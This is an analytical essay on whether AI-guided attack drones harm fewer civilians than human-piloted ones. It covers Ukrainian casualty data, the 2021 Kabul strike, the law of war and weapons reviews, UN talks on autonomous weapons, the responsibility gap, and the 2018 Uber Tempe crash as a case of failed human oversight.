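Limits set before launch and a rule for breaking off an attack would make an AI-guided drone safer than the same drone without them. Supporters of autonomy say that such a drone could also be safer than one flown by a human. Nobody has published the data to test this, but the record of human pilots in Ukraine is bad enough that the claim should be taken seriously.

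### The case for autonomy

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, first argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that armed robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. The robots would not have to be perfect. If soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in certain situations and robots would kill six, using the robots would save four people.

Arkin's reasons are mostly about human weakness. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot because he could die if he waits. A robot can take that risk. It feels no fear and no desire to avenge a dead friend. Arkin hoped that robots would also avoid fixed beliefs like those of the Vincennes crew.

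The first of these reasons is weaker for drones than for robots on the ground. A drone pilot sits kilometres from the person on the screen and can already wait safely, so the benefit comes from distance rather than autonomy. Anger and fixed beliefs can still affect a pilot watching by video. But software can also persist in an error, as when a tracker stays locked on the wrong truck.

Arkin's claim is also more conditional than it sounds in the debate. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin called the present toll of innocent civilians "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but recommended autonomous weapons only for specialised missions, such as guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and for high-intensity war between states, presumably because armies meet fewer civilians there. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin accepted that states should ban the technology if it can't reduce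 collateral damage.

A more practical argument is that better aim reduces the number of drones that miss. If an army wants to hit 100 vehicles and 15% of its drones succeed, it needs about 667 drones, and 567 of them land elsewhere. If 75% succeed, it needs about 133, and 33 miss. The success rates reported from Ukraine are rough, but even half that improvement would keep many explosive charges away from houses and roads.

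Another argument for battlefield AI is national survival. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, says that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that the law will always clash with this to some extent. Americans make a similar argument about competition with China and Russia. In the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), a critic of autonomous weapons concedes that a country that holds back may lose ground, but argues that military advantage doesn't justify every action.

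The survival argument is mostly about who wins, but in air defence it also bears on how many civilians die. Missiles and long-range drones caused 55% of Ukraine's civilian casualties in October 2026. UNITED24 Media credits cheap interceptor drones with nearly 30% of the aircraft and missiles that Ukraine brings down, with success rates of up to 95% when AI assists. An attack drone has nobody on board, and the sky over a Ukrainian city contains very few things that software could mistake for one. Falling debris can still kill people, but the case for autonomy seems much stronger here than for drones that search roads. Ukraine's defence ministry still requires a human to verify the interceptor's target.

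### What pilots did with a clear picture

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verifies civilian casualties and sorts them by weapon. Its short-range drone category covers small remote-controlled aircraft with a range of about 30 km, most of which send live video to a pilot. These drones killed 226 civilians and injured 1,528 in 2024, and killed 580 and injured 3,295 in 2025, according to *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026).

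Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in the first six months of 2026, up from 218 and 1,511 a year earlier. July was the worst month of the war for these drones, with 111 killed and 710 injured (Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026)). August was about as bad. UNN's *How many civilians in Ukraine were killed due to Russia’s aggression* (2026) attributes 30% of that month's 2,721 casualties to short-range drones. In September, they killed 87 and injured 475 (UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026)).

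The latest figures, from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), are 68 civilians killed and 380 injured in October. Casualties from all weapons fell in the Kherson region that month, which the mission thinks may be partly due to a temporary local ceasefire. The reports add up to roughly 5,500 civilians killed or injured by short-range drones in ten months, compared with 3,875 in all of 2025.

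*Deadly Drones* (2025), the mission's study of 3,030 earlier casualties, examined what the pilots could see. Investigators visited sites, interviewed survivors and reviewed more than 100 videos that pro-Russian channels posted from the Kherson region. The pilots struck people feeding dogs, gathering hay and waiting for buses, and attacked ambulances and first responders at least 29 times. In October 2024 a pilot dropped an explosive on a 68-year-old man who had noticed the drone following his car, got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands.

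Some pilots may have made honest mistakes, because soldiers on both sides have used civilian cars and the mission saw footage of this. It also noticed that men made up about two-thirds of the casualties from drones, against 50–55% from other weapons in the Kherson region. An artillery shell can't pick out men and a pilot can, so pilots may have been treating any man as a probable soldier. (Men may also spend more time in the open.)

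Mistakes don't explain most of the pattern, though. In some videos the pilot seemed to go for the first moving vehicle on the screen, as a badly limited autonomous drone would. The mission found the attacks in some areas consistent with a policy of striking any vehicle or person there. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Drones to Target Civilians in Alarming Development* (2025) describes footage of an attack on a civilian cyclist that a Russian military-affiliated channel captioned as an attack on soldiers. *They are hunting us*, a paper by the UN-appointed Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity in Kherson, mainly to spread terror. Both Russia and Ukraine deny targeting civilians.

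Ukrainian pilots are harder to assess because the mission has little access to Russian-occupied territory and had no public Ukrainian footage to review. *Deadly Drones* attributes 11% of the casualties, 61 killed and 282 injured, to attacks in that territory, including some on buses and ambulances.

All this is strong evidence that a camera, a working link and a human pilot don't protect civilians from an army that means to kill them. It is much weaker evidence that software would protect them, because a commander who wants every car attacked can put "civilian car" on the drone's list of targets, and the software won't prevent the attacks. Arkin's argument therefore applies best to an army that is trying to obey the law but whose soldiers sometimes fail to.

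### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

An American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, though the military was presumably trying to avoid harming civilians. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence suggested that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews followed a white Corolla for about eight hours and watched men load what the crews took for explosives. The crews fired a missile when the driver pulled into a courtyard.

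The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the courtyard belonged to his family. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The New York Times traced Ahmadi's day through interviews and security-camera footage, which showed him filling containers with water at his office. A week after that report, the Pentagon admitted its mistake. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, possibly children, but only after the missile was launched.

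Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the strike to execution errors, combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. The surveillance video showed a child at the site about two minutes before launch. General Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, and recommended assigning someone in the room to challenge the team's assumptions.

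The crews had a steady link and hours to look, which jamming takes away from pilots in Ukraine, but they misinterpreted what they saw. Target-recognition software would probably not have corrected them, because "white Toyota Corolla" was the right label for the car. A separate program that searched the video for people might have found the child, and two minutes was long enough to act on the finding. So the case supports giving human crews a second check, by software or by another person, more than it supports replacing them.

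### What a fair comparison would need

To compare piloted and AI-guided drones, a researcher would need the number of civilians harmed per strike for each. The UN has verified a minimum number of civilians harmed, but its published figures don't separate piloted drones from those with terminal guidance or autonomous target selection. Data on the number of strikes is mostly missing. Ukraine's defence ministry says it bought 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024, but that doesn't show how many strikes were carried out. Russian attacks caused most of the recorded casualties, and Russia publishes no comparable count.

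The strikes compared would also have to be in similar places. ZMINA's *The human safari* examines why so many civilians are killed and injured along the lower Dnipro, where the river keeps the armies apart and the fighting is light. Pilots there have towns within range and fewer battles to fight. Comparing their record with that of AI-guided drones sent against fuel depots in Crimea would make the software look far safer, even if it could not tell a bus from a tank.

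The targets and orders would also have to match for a fair comparison. A pilot told to hit anything that moves will harm more civilians than a drone restricted to tanks, regardless of whether a human or an AI does the aiming.

A fair comparison would have to count every strike, including those that hurt nobody. One drone in a group of about six killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The resulting average of half a death per drone is worthless as an estimate of typical harm, because the deaths are the reason anyone investigated. AFP's *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones* shows how much attention those deaths drew, but nobody outside the Russian military knows how many similar drones crashed in fields.

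The UN's figures also can't show how often pilots spare people, because when a pilot sees a child and turns away, there is no casualty to verify. An autonomous drone would have to match that restraint.

An army could fill most of these gaps by using one model of drone, randomly assigning a pilot or software to fly each final approach, and sending a second drone to film the result. If pilots harmed a civilian in 2% of strikes and software in 1%, the army would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine flies many times that number of drones, but crews at war have other uses for the second drone, and an army gains little by publishing its own mistakes.

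### Better aim can mean more harm

Suppose somebody did run that trial and software won. The number of civilians harmed could still go up, because an accurate weapon that needs few trained people is also a weapon that an army can use more often:

| | Strikes a month | Civilians harmed per 100 strikes | Civilians harmed a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piloted drones | 1,000 | 4 | 40 |
| AI-guided drones | 5,000 | 2 | 100 |

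Each strike is half as dangerous to civilians, but the army makes five times as many, so total harm is two and a half times as high. Total harm would fall only if the army made fewer than twice as many strikes. Civilians fared better in the earlier example of 100 vehicles because it fixed the number of targets. Here, the army keeps finding new targets until it runs out of drones.

Ukraine's experience with piloted drones more closely matches the table. *Deadly Drones* found that better targeting had made attacks more precise without giving civilians more protection. Over about a year, the drones' range grew from around 10 km to around 30 km, putting more towns within reach. Drones are also cheap enough to use against a single cyclist, on whom few commanders would spend a missile. The supply of skilled pilots still partly limits the number of attacks, and autonomy would loosen that limit.

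Drones may, however, replace artillery that would have killed more people. The UN's totals don't rule this out, but they give it little support. Civilian casualties from all weapons in the first ten months of 2026 were 63% higher than a year earlier, though long-range missiles and drones account for much of the increase.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of autonomy can fairly say that human control doesn't guarantee restraint. In Kherson, pilots attacked people they could plainly see, and in Kabul, careful professionals misread a man with water containers as a threat. Supporters can also point to narrow uses, above all interceptors, where software might well save civilians. But nobody has shown that today's AI-guided attack drones harm fewer civilians per strike than human-piloted ones, and by Arkin's own standard, supporters have to show this before they can claim it.

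Critics can't show that AI-guided drones harm more civilians than human pilots do, but they can argue that human control is still worth having despite human error. A pilot can refuse an unlawful order, and one who obeys it leaves a witness and often a video, which is how investigators learned so much about Kherson. A drone with no link provides neither the chance of refusal nor that evidence. Some critics would still object even if a trial showed that the software harmed fewer civilians. *Robots and Respect*, a philosophical review of the debate between Arkin and his opponents, concludes that the case for considering such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support the demand for a ban.

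## What does the law require, and who answers for a wrongful strike?

No treaty deals specifically with AI-guided drones, but the law of war still applies to them, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. A hypothetical strike helps show what the law requires of the people involved and which of them would answer for the result.

A crew sends a drone with terminal guidance towards a military lorry parked on a road 6 km away. The operator marks the lorry from 500 m, then jamming cuts the link. A minibus pulls in behind the lorry, the tracker switches to it, and 25 seconds after lock-on the drone kills three passengers.

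### What a commander owes before launch

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Article 57 of the protocol requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to take precautions. They must verify the target and choose the less harmful weapon where feasible, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible at the time, given military needs.

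The duty to cancel is hard to apply to a drone that has lost its link. The minibus is plainly civilian, but nobody can see the camera footage that could show this. On a narrow reading, the crew breaks no rule after lock-on, because nobody learns anything that would require them to stop. An army would then benefit from choosing weapons that send nothing back. It makes more sense to require a commander who gives up the chance to cancel to check more carefully before launch and to have a reason for using a weapon that nobody can recall. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, and they are legally expected to verify the target before they fire.

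Suppose the crew also had a fibre-optic drone, whose cable easily reaches 6 km. The commander would then have to explain why he didn't use it. He would have a good reason if the lorry was about to leave and the fibre-optic drone was too slow. Having more of the other kind would be a weaker reason, though an army may reasonably save scarce drones for targets that need them.

The principle of distinction prohibits attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Whether a type of drone is indiscriminate depends on how often it hits what its crews marked, in the conditions where the army uses it, so one strike on the wrong vehicle doesn't settle the question. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A soldier can apply that rule by hesitating, but detection software needs a numerical threshold, and the protocol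 doesn't give one. An army that lets a drone strike anything scoring above 0.6 has decided how much doubt it will tolerate, even if no lawyer reviewed the setting.

Proportionality is hard to apply because the result can depend on whether a commander assesses launches separately or together. Suppose he launches fifty drones at fifty lorries, knowing that one in fifty hits a civilian vehicle and kills three people. He should expect three civilian deaths. If he treats each launch as a separate attack, he weighs 0.06 of a death against one lorry, which is easier to dismiss than three deaths. Lawyers also disagree about whether a known chance of hitting the wrong vehicle belongs in this calculation, since proportionality is mainly about bystanders near the right one. If it doesn't, only the duty to take precautions covers that risk.

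### What a weapons review covers

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a user can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy.

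The state reviews its own weapon, though, and doesn't have to publish the result. The review also can't settle whether each use of the weapon is lawful. Wood and colleagues observe that whether a use is permissible usually depends far more on the context and the limits on use than on the system itself. A reviewer could properly approve the tracker in the example for single vehicles on open ground. That approval would help the people in the minibus only if the reviewer recorded the restriction and somebody passed it on to the crew.

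A Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 says that lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is enough time to read a test report, but probably not to commission a new test if the report leaves out convoys. The memorandum covers weapons that shoot down drones, and rushing their review is less risky than rushing the review of drones that attack vehicles.

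### What the American directive requires when the link fails

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets limits on time and area. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon must be designed so that, if its communications link degrades or fails, it does not select and engage targets that an operator has not already selected. A drone that loses contact after lock-on may therefore continue to the target its operator selected, but its designers may not program it to look for another.

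The drone in the example could comply with this rule and still hit the minibus, because a tracking error, not its design, led it there. The directive deals with such errors separately, through testing and the duty to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels.

The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

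Because the directive is only department policy, the Pentagon can change it without Congress, and it is doing so. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the department 90 days to update the directive, according to Tan's Xinhua report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). The department had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

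In April, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which NDTV quotes as saying that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon official who commented on it said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but that statement describes current practice and doesn't rule out a future change.

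### What Ukraine's rule seems to mean

Defence companies told New Scientist that Ukraine bans AI in the final stage of an attack. The ban must concern the final decision, because a literal reading would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukraine buys by the thousand and tests in public trials. A human has to confirm the target, and software may then fly the drone into it. The crew in the example complied because the operator confirmed the lorry.

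It is unclear from the companies' description whether tests like those in Crimea are exempt from the rule, or what happens to a unit that ignores it. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина (2026), in *Россия не сняла возражений*, reports that manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators, but expect that a person will still decide whether to strike. A country fighting for survival can quickly change either that expectation or the rule.

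### What was cut from the UN text

International rules would be harder to change. Most attempts to write them have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group finished a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation that IANS summarised. They removed a requirement that weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a reference to ethics, and a provision that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch said the final text also no longer refers to explainability and traceability,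 which would help investigators work out how a system reached a decision. The text still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

The loss of traceability matters most for the people in the minibus. Requiring human review would not have helped them, because a human did review the target. If the law had required usable records, their families could at least have learned whether the tracker had switched, and whether it had done so before.

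The United States had objected before September. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that at a session in 2025 the United States said "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war, and Russia called it subjective. Turkey later stated its understanding that such phrases "do not establish new legal standards", according to the United Nations transcript. They are right that the phrase isn't in the older treaties. But Article 57 places its duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, and a person can't verify a target or weigh expected deaths without using some judgement.

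### The vote in October and the conference in November

Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed in October that the convention's November conference should launch negotiations on a legally binding agreement. That month, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

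The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled at once because Russia objected to observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, joining the debate. Infocom reports that the conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The 128 parties agreed that the expert group should spend two years drafting an "instrument" and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on a word that news agencies translate as "develop" or "elaborate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

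The main participants had wanted quite different things:

| Participant | What it wanted | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seven proposing states | A binding agreement, within a year | Weapons are developing faster than diplomacy |
| Red Cross | Negotiations on a binding protocol | Existing law doesn't answer every question about these weapons |
| United States | Five years of talks on a non-binding text | International law already provides a framework |
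| Russia | No binding agreement | Talks on restrictions are premature |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations that leave the legal status open | A text needs to attract consensus |

Reports differ on the last group. РБК-Украина cites The Guardian as listing Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of a binding agreement. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, cites a campaigner who describes them as open to either form of agreement. Germany's foreign ministry has said that it would join negotiations on a binding protocol but could also support something else (Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*), so the Reuters account seems more accurate, at least for Germany.

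China's position is less clear. The Guardian lists it among the states that support a new protocol or are ready to, although it had abstained in October. The Guardian also lists Ukraine, even though Ukraine has tested autonomous drones in combat. A treaty that bound Russia too would presumably suit Ukraine.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while acknowledging a "glass half full or half empty" (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*), but the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, A News reports. Before November the expert group could only discuss elements of an instrument, and now it has to draft one by a deadline. Russia and the United States can still block the draft in 2028, just as they could block a treaty in 2026.

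### Does existing law need a treaty?

Opponents of a treaty reasonably start from the fact that a commander who sends a drone to kill civilians commits a war crime under present law, whatever software is on board. A new protocol would not make the act any more illegal.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees that existing law restricts autonomous weapons. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes two tiers of new rules. States would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. They would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. The ICRC states that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. It argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns, and that states banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. Human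 Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also raises the risks of indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability.

The disagreement is largely about what the existing duties imply. Suppose an army sends a drone to search an inhabited town for twenty minutes with nobody watching. If the duty to take precautions already forbids that, a treaty would mostly spell out existing obligations, and lawful armies would lose little by signing. If the duty allows it, present law gives the town's inhabitants very little protection. Opponents of a treaty therefore can't easily claim both that existing law is sufficient and that a treaty would take away something they need. They can still argue that detailed rules would quickly become outdated, or that careful states would obey them while others cheated. The ban on blinding lasers doesn't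 fully resolve the concern about cheating, because few armies had planned to rely on such lasers, whereas both sides in Ukraine depend on drones.

Even the treaty that campaigners want would probably not cover the strike on the minibus, because an operator selected the lorry. That means the drone isn't an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition.

States could also go around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a negotiating conference must meet if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree to a proposal for a new protocol. But Article 8 also says that the conference must adopt a protocol in the same way as the states adopted the convention, so the argument over consensus could start again there. States could instead negotiate a separate treaty, like those on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But a treaty binds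 only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia joined neither of those.

### The responsibility gap

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, told Reuters that some states want new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps", because the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines (ThePrint). Philosophers had described such a gap two decades earlier.

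In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does, because the operator can predict and control it. If the machine fails to behave as specified, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither of them could have predicted or prevented. Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unfair, so society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

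In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He held that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and argued that nobody would be if a machine chose its own targets. The programmers may have warned that the machine could choose wrongly, and the more it decides for itself, the less its choices are theirs. The commander ordered the mission but didn't determine what the machine would attack. The machine can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

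Both arguments assume machines more independent than the drone in the example. Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning in use, but engineers typically retrain a drone's software on the ground, so someone can test the exact version that will fly. Sparrow had in mind robots whose decisions are in some sense their own, which doesn't describe a tracker that confused two vehicles.

A gap in responsibility can still open when several people each do something small and excusable. Suppose that in the manufacturer's tests, the tracker switched from one vehicle to the other in one of every forty runs where two vehicles stood close together. The manufacturer told the defence ministry, which filed the report, and the crew never saw it. The commander, who was losing drones to jamming, had ordered crews to lock on as early as they could.

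### The operator

The operator followed orders and aimed at a military lorry. The Rome Statute (1998), the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to *intentionally* direct attacks against civilians. The operator did not intend to attack civilians, so the operator did not commit this crime.

An inquiry could still blame the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France 447.

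An inquiry that examined only the operator's conduct would mostly misplace the fault. His mark on the screen is the only human action in the drone's final half-minute, and an investigator could truthfully write that he locked on from 500 m when he could have waited. But his superiors had ordered him to lock on early, and only the ministry and the manufacturer knew how often the tracker failed.

This doesn't always happen. The Defense Science Board's account of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns attributed them in large part to the automated procedure and the crews' training. Operators can also deserve blame. If this operator had seen the minibus indicating to pull in and had known that the tracker confused neighbouring vehicles, he should have waited or chosen another target.

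Insisting that a human approve every strike can make the crumple zone worse, because it guarantees that there will be an operator to blame.

### The commander

The usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that commanders are responsible for what their forces do. It combines two legal ideas, and only one of them fits.

*Command responsibility* makes a commander liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, because a crime requires a guilty mind. The operator didn't commit one either, so the doctrine doesn't apply.

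The better reply is that the commander is responsible for his own decision. In the Lieber Institute article that proposed mapped limits, Carey writes that a commander who employs an autonomous system is employing a weapon. The commander in the example ordered early lock-on and sent out drones without asking how their trackers behaved near other vehicles. If asking was feasible, he may have breached the duty to take precautions.

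A breach of that duty is not automatically a war crime, though, and prosecutions would mostly fail for lack of intent. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A one-in-forty risk falls far short of that. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard in its *Galić* judgment (2003), on the siege of Sarajevo, holding that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence was not. Under that standard, a prosecutor might succeed against a commander who knew that the tracker switched in half of such attacks and used it in a busy street anyway. A commander who never asked would probably be negligent, and so not guilty under either standard.

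A prosecutor would also have to prove what the commander knew. The drone destroyed its own records, so the evidence would have to come from test reports, orders and messages, most of which the army holds. Knowledge is easier to prove after repeated strikes, because a commander whose drones have hit three minibuses can hardly claim ignorance.

One proposal would make knowledge easier to prove. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested turning the legal checks on an attack into weights that a commander assigns before launch and the system logs. Carey quotes him as saying that accountability would then follow "the commander who set the weights". This would work well for a choice such as how high to set the detection threshold, but less well for the minibus, because no weight that the commander set caused the tracker to switch.

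Outside international criminal law, armies can discipline officers for negligence under their own military codes, without proving intent. But they don't always do so. The US Navy disciplined nobody after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, and the inspector general who reviewed the Kabul strike found no violation of the law of war. People made the fatal errors in both cases. Much of the responsibility gap that critics attribute to machines therefore already existed for honest mistakes in war. Software could widen it by producing more errors that no particular person made.

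### The developer

The manufacturer knew the most about the tracker and was furthest from the attack. Its engineers would be criminally liable only if they had knowingly helped someone commit a crime, and the crew did not commit one.

Civil claims are difficult too. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about to the government. If this manufacturer were American and the other conditions were met, its report to the ministry would protect it, even though the report never reached the crew. Some families of the Iran Air victims sued the companies that built the Aegis system, but an appeals court dismissed their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). American law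 protects the military from such suits over its wartime combat activities, and the court extended that protection to the suppliers.

Some suppliers try to limit how armies use their products. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, refused to let the Defense Department use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department, which wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. An appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

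A supplier's restriction on fully autonomous weapons can cover one step of an attack and leave the others unrestricted. IANS cites a Washington Post report that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. People presumably approved those strikes, so the restriction might not apply, yet the use could still carry all the risks of hurried human approval. A supplier also has influence only over customers who need its permission. Nvidia, for example, had no say in how Russian engineers used the modules found in the Molniya drones.

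### The state

The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The families of the dead would not have to show which individual was at fault, or that anyone intended the deaths. The ministry's filed report would count heavily against the state, because its officials knew about the defect even if the commander didn't.

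But the families would still have to show a violation. If the ministry had warned the crew, the operator had waited for a clear road, and the tracker had failed anyway, the state could argue that its forces had taken every feasible precaution. In that case, perhaps no one would have broken the law.

Anyone bringing a claim also needs a court that can hear it. National courts usually do not hear suits against a foreign state for what its army did in war, and international courts mostly hear cases between states that have accepted their jurisdiction. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the shootdown, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

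Families in Zaporizhzhia have one advantage over the Iranian families of 1988. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, records claims for deaths caused by Russia's aggression. A family must document the death and connect it to the war, but doesn't have to show whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

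## Does human oversight fail in the same ways in civilian AI?

Investigators of civilian accidents often have evidence that is missing after a drone strike, such as sensor logs, video of the operator and answers that a company has to give. Civilian cases can therefore show in more detail how a human check fails, though each is only partly comparable to the use of drones.

### The Tempe crash, 2018

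On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's records, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached at about 44 mph (20 m/s):

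| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
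| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the program treated the pedestrian as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A drone's tracker makes a similar mistake when it assigns one vehicle's identity to another, although the Uber error involved only one object.

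The program detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then delay hard braking for one second, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Vasquez was supposed to take over during that second, but the program didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 m from Herzberg. Even then the car did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision altogether.

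The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the braking would have worked.

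The alert came too late for Vasquez to react, just as video that arrives two seconds late can leave a drone operator no time to respond. But Vasquez could also have watched the road, whereas a drone operator who has lost the link can't see anything, however attentive he is. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and for 34% of the time the car was moving.

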